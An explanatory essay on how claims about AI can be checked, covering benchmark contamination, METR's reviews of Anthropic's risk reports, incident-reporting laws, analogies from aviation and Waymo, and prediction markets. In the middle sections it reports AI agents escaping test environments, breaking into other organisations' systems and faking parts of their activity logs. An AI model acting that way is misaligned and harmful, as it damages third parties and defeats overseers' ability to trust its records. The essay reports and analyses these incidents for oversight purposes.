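Even with the 50 problems, Epoch AI could detect only a large distortion. If a model's true ability is 25% on both the 250 problems with known solutions and the 50 without, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is

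$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\frac{1}{250} + \frac{1}{50}\right)} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}.$$

The model would have to score about 13 points higher on the 250 problems before chance became an unlikely explanation. This test would catch a developer whose model had memorised a large share of the answers, but probably not one whose model had memorised a few.

OpenAI's funding doesn't seem to have bought favourable results from Epoch AI, whose own score for o3-mini was only a third of OpenAI's. The bigger concern is that OpenAI could study test problems its rivals weren't allowed to see. This could have given it an unfair advantage even if everyone at Epoch AI was honest, and until the o3 announcement, readers had no way to know they should ask about it.

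### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic raises the questions about access and editing most clearly. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026). In one section, it argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

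METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop METR from publishing it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities, but they called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

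The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold the examples, but they were unfavorable to the company, as Dye's theory would lead a reader to fear. METR at least told the public this in its review.

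METR had found problems in Anthropic's evidence before. Anthropic's February report argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests.

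Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions.

METR published its first results under high access on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe had been low. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

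METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

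So METR knew much more in November than in October, but outsiders could check less of its reasoning. That makes its judgement and independence matter more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict. Outsiders could then tell a careful evaluator from a careless one, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

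### Is METR too close to the companies?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR's staff are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

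*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives more examples. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead investigators of a hacking incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though METR said he did so after the investigation ended. People in the industry reply that the field is small and that former employees of AI companies are well qualified to test their models. Both points can be true, and accountants' rules will be hard to follow in a field with few experts.

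Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, but the evidence that METR is too lenient is weaker. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic probably wouldn't report a miscounted survey or call the company's evidence inadequate. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict in all three of these reviews, and a friendly evaluator might well criticise the paperwork while approving the conclusion. A second evaluator without these ties could help settle this by reading the same internal material and reaching its own verdict before seeing METR's.

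### Choosing what the evaluator sees

A developer that decides what an evaluator examines can shape the findings without editing the report. Some critics of AI developers want evaluators to refuse any job whose limits they can't disclose, because a narrow test can produce an honest but misleadingly reassuring result. The developer can then quote only the reassuring part. For example, it could truthfully write that METR agreed the risk was low and leave out what METR thought of the evidence.

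Readers can also mistake a limited review for a full audit. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 but had to leave out some details, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, said that the omissions hadn't affected METR's conclusions and that the evaluation was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

An outside evaluator's findings depend on the data the company supplies, as the investigation of OpenAI's hacking incident shows. AI agents run by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 700 agents took part. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. If the investigators had stopped at the first batch, they could have described it accurately and still missed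 much of what happened.

Sometimes the prospect of an outside check brings a problem to light without the evaluator having to find it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. In Gujarat, too, part of the benefit came from how plants behaved once they expected an honest audit.

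These cases support giving evaluators as much access as possible, but every outsider who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves. The company's rivals would also want to know how it trains its models. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit, and that attackers probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

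One answer is to grant access in stages, according to what the evaluator needs to establish:

- **Does the released model score what the developer says it does?** Anybody with an ordinary account can test this.
- **How dangerous could the model be without its safeguards?** The evaluator needs a version with the safeguards removed, and should first show that it can protect it.
- **Does the company notice when its models misbehave?** For this a small team with strong security has to read internal transcripts and talk to staff.

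Each evaluator should claim only what its level of access can support. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Under staged access, the developer decides when an evaluator moves up a stage, so it could keep a tough evaluator at the first stage for years by citing security. Publishing the conditions for each stage in advance would make that harder. Evaluators could also list everything they asked for and didn't get, which takes almost no effort, so readers would know that the missing information exists.

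Asking several companies the same questions also helps, because a refusal stands out when the others have agreed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

### Paying for evaluators that developers can't drop

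Most current arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, it is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy that also makes money by helping companies adopt AI. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good, but that relying on their goodwill isn't enough.

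Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company can remove its evaluators. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motivation to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them, and the company under review would have to reveal its work to competitors.

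In some circumstances, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access that can include the source code. A developer can't drop the Commission as it could an evaluator it had hired. But the Commission still has to find enough people who understand the models and don't already work for the companies that make them.

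Duflo and colleagues describe some intermediate designs from finance. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but this wasn't adopted, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to be paid upfront, which makes it harder for a company to withhold the fee until it gets a rating it likes.

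The design closest to Gujarat's would make developers pay into a common fund, from which a separate body would assign and pay evaluators. A compulsory fund would also deal with the free-rider problem. It wouldn't be cheap. The fee in Gujarat was almost 90% higher than what plants had been paying, before the cost of repeat checks. Suppose a thorough evaluation of a leading model costs $2 million, developers release ten such models a year, and a second team repeats a fifth of the work. The annual bill would be about

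$$10 \times \$2\text{ million} \times 1.2 = \$24\text{ million}.$$

Large developers could easily afford that, but a flat fee would be hard on small ones, so the fund would probably have to base its fees on revenue. Evaluations could also delay launches, and a developer waiting for an evaluator would lose sales to rivals whose models had already passed.

Somebody would also have to decide which evaluators qualify. Developers would want evaluators they know, and campaigners would want tougher ones. Curi reports that some White House officials already see evaluators as too close to the leading companies. If the government ran the fund, it could choose harsh evaluators for companies it disliked, and Anthropic would have reason to worry about that after the shutdown of Fable 5. Choosing evaluators by lot from a published list would limit such favouritism, as long as both sides had accepted the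 list before anyone knew which model would be evaluated next.

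## Can mandatory reporting produce facts that all sides accept?

Some of the most informative evidence about AI in 2026 came from accidents rather than from the planned tasks that outside evaluators use. AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. With these reports, people who think AI is overhyped and people who think it is dangerous could at least argue from the same records.

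### What incidents show, and what they leave out

Once an agent has broken into a real company's servers, nobody can claim that it could only do so in a laboratory, whereas people can always dispute whether a benchmark score reflects the right elicitation. Incidents also reveal behaviour that testers weren't looking for. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could hack, and learned that they would attack a company outside the test.

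Incidents are much weaker evidence of what a model *can't* do. A model with a clean record may lack the ability, have good safeguards or have few users, or its developer may have missed an incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. A developer that watches its models closely will find more incidents than a careless one, and may look worse as a result.

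Incident reports usually leave out near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. They also leave out successes. A model that handles a million refunds correctly generates no reports, so a list of incidents will make any widely used product look bad.

Readers can't interpret a count of incidents without knowing how much use it came from. Anthropic first found three break-ins in its hacking tests, or one in 47,000 transcripts. A wider search brought the total to four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. A critic could quote the first rate and a salesperson the second, which is about 2,500 times lower. The first is the better guide to the risk of running hacking tests, since most of the 481 million transcripts presumably came from models doing something else.

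### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law. The EU's AI Act also requires reporting, and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers can comply.

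| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
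| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for initial reports under the code |
| Who sees it | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other officials | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may also share it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
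| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, a "catastrophic risk" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Falls in share prices don't count as damage. The penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also requires these developers to pay for the office that oversees them.

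The code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The breach category comes closest to what happened in 2026. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers testing before release, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, developers wouldn't have to report accidents in many of the tests where a new model's abilities first become apparent.

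*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also points out the difference between the computing thresholds. This difference matters because some frontier models may fall below California's threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, so its totals could be higher than Kaplan's. But if a model is below the threshold, California only encourages its developer to report incidents. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition.

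Some other duties deal with problems that incident reports can't solve. Large developers must send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This gives officials some information about models the public may not know exist. A developer that redacts a safety document has to describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, so readers know something is missing.

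Both states also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Investor protection law rarely punishes a company for making its model look weak, but this ban could apply to a developer that knowingly understated its model's ability to help build a weapon.

### California's first test

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in a post cited in a California State Assembly background paper. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

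Nobody had died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The law's last category is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and METR's investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer must judge this itself before it reports anything, and it has a reason to decide that the risk hasn't increased.

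New York uses the same definition, so the incident wouldn't have been reportable there either, despite the state's shorter deadline. But that deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by keeping an internal investigation open.

Since the law didn't require a report, OpenAI decided how much outsiders could examine. Mission Local reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research could cover only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. A legal duty could set the scope of such an investigation before anyone knew what it would find.

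So far there is little evidence about how many reports the new laws produce. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027, and New York's is due in 2028. Both reports will combine and anonymise the incidents, so the public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted of California's report.

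If California's first count is zero, it will be about as hard to interpret as the unticked automation box on New York's layoff notices. Developers may have had no serious incidents, the definition may have excluded the ones they had, or a developer may have broken the law by not reporting. A count of five would be only slightly easier to interpret. Without the developers' names, nobody outside government could divide each developer's incidents by how much people used its models, and the states don't have to ask for usage figures on their reporting forms.

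*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws, and recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though both companies would have to meet any stricter requirements. In November, a state report recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), but these are only recommendations so far.

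Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the bill, which it had earlier opposed. The request may be sincere, but it also suits a company that has already disclosed an embarrassing incident. If only one developer reports its accidents, its models look the most dangerous. Requiring every developer to report removes that disadvantage.

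### When disclosure leads to an investigation

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. California's attorney general is also investigating the OpenAI incident.

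These inquiries aren't necessarily a punishment for disclosure. Regulators have good reason to investigate software that breaks into other companies, whoever reveals it, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret once Hugging Face had noticed it. But a developer that has seen what happened to these two may be less willing to disclose an incident nobody else knows about.

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer $D$ in legal fees, investigations and lost customers. If it says nothing, outsiders find out with probability $p$, and it then pays $D$ plus an extra penalty $F$ for hiding the incident. The developer does better by disclosing only if

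$$D < p(D + F), \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > D \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If disclosure costs $50 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $150 million to deter it. California's maximum for failing to report is $1 million. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the EU's maximum would be $900 million, which is easily enough if the company expects the Commission to impose it. A loss of trust could add to the penalty, especially for a company that sells security products.

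Larger fines aren't the only solution. A government can also make disclosure cheaper or concealment easier to discover.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

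The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation send voluntary reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally can't use the reports against them.

A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can also avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five years can't use it. The system lowers $D$ in the formula for honest mistakes and leaves it high for the worst conduct.

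Under SB 53, the public can't get AI developers' incident reports through records requests, but California's Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. A developer that reports an incident could therefore be supplying evidence to the FTC.

There are good arguments against copying the aviation system for AI companies. Pilots who fly carelessly risk their own lives and gain little, while a developer that skips a safeguard may launch its product months earlier. If filing a report protected the developer from punishment, skipping the safeguard would be more profitable. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. Hundreds of thousands of people hold American pilot's licences, but only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a detailed report would often reveal which company filed it. Customers may also reasonably want to know which company's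 agents broke into someone's servers.

The case for protection is strongest for individual employees who report near misses. An engineer who left a test environment open by mistake could report it without risking their career, and other developers could check for the same error. The company would still be liable if its agents harmed anyone. These reports wouldn't show how often mistakes happen, because people choose whether to file them. For the same reason, researchers can't use counts from aviation's reporting system to show that a type of mistake is becoming more common.

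### How Waymo gets to 82%

Crash reporting for driverless cars is probably the best example of AI reporting that opponents could use to settle an argument. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles, and it publishes the data under each company's name. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

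To calculate a figure like this, Waymo divides the number of injury crashes it has reported by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. It compares that rate with one for human drivers, which it estimates from police crash records and traffic data for the same areas, adjusting for where in a city its cars drive. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would mean about 194 for Waymo's cars.

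The crash reports are compulsory, but the federal rule doesn't require Waymo to report total miles, so that figure comes mostly from the company. Even so, Waymo's true mileage would have to be below 49 million, less than a fifth of the stated figure, for its crash rate to match the human one.

The human rate leaves more room for judgement. Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report even small ones. In earlier analyses Waymo therefore raised the human rate, using a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If the 82% relies on the same correction, removing it would lower the human rate to 68% of its former value, and the reduction would become

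$$1 - \frac{0.18}{0.68} \approx 74\%.$$

Sceptics who rejected the correction entirely would still have to accept a large reduction. They could also do the calculation themselves, because Waymo publishes data behind its comparisons.

The rate covers only injury crashes. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so the episode would not affect the 82%. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

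Car crashes can be counted per mile driven, but chatbots and AI agents have no obvious equivalent unit of use. An hour spent summarising emails carries much less risk than an hour of hacking tests, so a developer could lower its overall incident rate per hour just by gaining more ordinary users. Regulators could require separate totals for a few kinds of use, such as tests of hacking ability and agents with access to customers' systems. Developers would still have some discretion over borderline cases, but outsiders could at least see whether incidents were growing faster than use.

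A mandatory report can also be false. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to federal regulators left out the dragging. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The crash was on video and the victim survived, so the truth was likely to come out. If a developer leaves something out of a report on an unreleased AI model, its own employees may be the only people who know.

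### Employees who know the truth

Protecting employees who speak up raises the risk that concealment will be discovered. Insiders also tend to know first. For example, about two years before the SEC published its findings on Presto, an executive at the company complained that people were doing the AI's work.

SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

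These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A salesperson who discovers that the company has misled regulators would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That law may not help someone who reports something alarming but legal, such as a serious incident below the reporting threshold.

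SB 53 also limits whom employees can tell. They may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues, but the law doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. In the EU, general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission has set up a channel for anonymous reports.

An insider can be wrong, hold a grudge, or be so worried about AI that they mistake an ordinary bug for a cover-up. A tip is therefore most useful when it identifies a document that investigators can obtain. California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, so an employee who believes a redaction hides a bad test result can tell the attorney general which passage to ask for.

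## Can prediction markets and forecasting contests reward honest estimates?

Incident reports and whistleblowers can establish what an AI system has already done, but they can't settle disagreements about what AI will do next year or in ten years. One alternative is to ask everyone for probabilities, wait for the outcome, and reward whoever was closest. Forecasting contests do this with points and prizes, and prediction markets do it with traders' own money.

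### The cost of exaggerating

The *Brier score* is a common way to grade a forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a model has a 70% chance of passing some test by December. If the forecaster reports 70%, the penalty will be $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if the model passes and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it fails, for an expected penalty of

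$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21.$$

Reporting 90% gives an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. For any report $r$, the expected penalty is $0.21 + (r - 0.7)^2$, which is lowest when the forecaster reports their actual estimate, 70%. A scoring method with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

The extra 0.04 is large for this field. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives average Brier scores of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and 0.101 for the AI model GPT-4.5.

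But a forecaster who believes 70% does better by saying 90% if the exaggeration brings anything worth more than the 0.04 it takes off the expected score, such as a bonus or a better chance of being quoted. Suppose instead that each extra percentage point of optimism earns the forecaster only 0.002 elsewhere. Saying 90% then gains 0.04 and loses 0.04, but saying 80% gains 0.02 and loses only 0.01. The first few points of exaggeration barely lower the expected score, so even a weak outside incentive will shift the report a little.

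Contest prizes are small compared with what some forecasters could gain outside the contest. Metaculus, a forecasting website, offers a total of $5,000 in prizes for its Fall 2026 Cup, which wouldn't sway an executive whose company is raising billions. An organiser could remove much of the outside reward by keeping forecasts anonymous, because forecasters couldn't then use them to impress investors.

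A contest that pays only for first place can also reward exaggerated forecasts, even with a proper scoring rule. Suppose 100 people all believe that each of five unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening. If 99 report 70% for each event and one reports 100%, the one who reported 100% wins when all five happen, which has a probability of $0.7^5$, or about 17%. If everyone had reported honestly, each person would have had a 1% chance of winning.

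### What goes into a market price

On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely and sees the contract selling for 40 cents expects to make 30 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, and people who think the price is too high push it down by selling. If all the traders bet the amounts that would make their money grow fastest in the long run, the price ends up at the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. With $900 behind a belief of 30% and $100 behind a belief of 80%, the price is

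$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.35, \text{ or } 35 \text{ cents}.$$

Traders who are often wrong lose money, and so lose influence over the market price. Until that happens, a rich trader with a poor estimate affects the price more than several better-informed traders with little to bet.

Prices are less informative when few people trade. Struct's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) shows a market on which model would top the Arena leaderboard that day. About a week before, 105 traders had exchanged roughly $8,000. A developer could push up the price on its own model in such a market for less than the cost of an advertisement, then quote that price to reporters. Manipulation would be harder in the biggest AI markets. DeFi Rate lists one month's market on the best AI company in which Polymarket's volume was about $7.5 million, enough to attract traders who would bet against a manipulated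 price.

Long waits for payment also weaken prediction markets. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 90% chance of happening within ten years, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if the event happens is worth $0.90/1.04^{10}$ dollars today, or about 61 cents. A bet against the event is worth about 7 cents, so nobody will make it unless the contract's price is above 93 cents. Between 61 and 93 cents, both sides would rather leave their money in the bank, so a price in that range is a poor guide to the probability. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds, but that wouldn't help a market on whether AI will kill everyone, because people who bet that it will could never collect.

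### Insiders who know the answer

A developer's employees may know a release date weeks in advance. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13, 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* describes 13 new accounts that bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser.

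Neither episode proves that anyone had inside information, since some accounts will guess right by luck. But OpenAI did fire an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, though it didn't disclose the person's name or trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since March 2023. The company relied on features such as account age and bet size, so some of the positions could be innocent.

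*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million by using the company's confidential data. The data allegedly included which singer would be the year's most searched person, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026).

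Insider bets make prices more accurate. If OpenAI's staff quietly bet on an upcoming launch, the price rises and everyone can infer that the launch is near. But these bets can also hurt people outside the market by revealing secrets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this danger for armed forces, and a US soldier has pleaded not guilty to using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president. A bet on an unreleased model's hacking ability could alert attackers to a weakness that developers are still trying to fix.

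Insiders also drive away other traders. Take a contract that pays $1 if a launch happens, and suppose the launch has a 50% chance. One trader in five knows the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. When someone wants to buy, the launch will happen 60% of the time, because insiders buy only when they know it is coming. A seller therefore has to charge 60 cents to break even and, by the same reasoning, a buyer can pay only 40 cents when someone wants to sell. An honest outsider who thinks the chance is 55% now has no reason to trade, so the price won't reflect that estimate.

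### When a leaderboard decides who gets paid

A market needs a rule for deciding who won, and "the best AI model" can mean different things. The June market used the Arena's ranking without its adjustment for length and formatting. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a 2025 market that used scores with the adjustment and broke ties alphabetically, so Google would have beaten xAI in a tie. The same votes could produce different winners under the two rules. Both markets also have the leaderboard's weaknesses, including that it rewards whatever pleases voters.

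The money gives people a new reason to interfere with the votes. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by Castle, which sells protection against bots, points out that a trader with no connection to a model's developer could profit by inflating the model's ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* tested this kind of attack using about 1.7 million past votes. Voting only for the target model was inefficient, because that model appeared in about 1% of contests. But the Arena calculates all the scores together, so votes on other models also affect the target's rank. When the attack included those contests, hundreds of votes could be enough to move it. The experiment shows that rigging is feasible, but it doesn't show whether traders have done it.

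Errors in an answer key can also affect whether a forecast is judged correct. In 2025, forecasters predicted future scores on FrontierMath before Epoch AI found fatal errors in about a third of its problems. If each of those errors made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored only about 67%. If Epoch AI had not corrected the benchmark, a forecast of 97% by 2030 could have failed however good AI became.

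Using human judges avoids these errors but introduces others. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The question will have a clear answer, but forecasters had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes, and several people told DL News that well-timed arguments can sway those votes.

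### Repairing a question

Consider the question "Will AI be able to handle refunds as well as people by the end of 2027?" A salesperson and a sceptic could look at the same evidence and each claim to have won. It takes several repairs to prevent that:

1. "AI" could mean a secret prototype or an old free chatbot. Change it to "any AI system that an American retailer can buy on December 1, 2027".
2. "Handle refunds" doesn't say which refunds. Use 500 requests drawn at random from those that three named retailers receive that November. No model on sale will have memorised the answers, because the requests are too new.
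3. A system that gets a refund right on its tenth try is little use to a shop. Allow one attempt per request, no human help and a maximum cost of $1, and count a success only if the right records change. The developer may choose the scaffold, so that nobody can blame a bad result on poor elicitation.
4. "As well as people" needs a number. Have ten clerks with at least a year's experience handle the same requests, and require the system to match their median score.
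5. Somebody has to give the verdict. Name an outside evaluator, have two reviewers check every answer without knowing who produced it, and allow two weeks for corrections. If the test hasn't taken place by the end of January 2028, cancel the question and return any stakes.

The resulting question is long and dull, but the salesperson and the sceptic can both give it a probability. Luck still matters in a close contest, since a score of 90% on 500 requests has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The test also costs money. A yes wouldn't show that retailers will replace their clerks, so that needs a separate question about employment.

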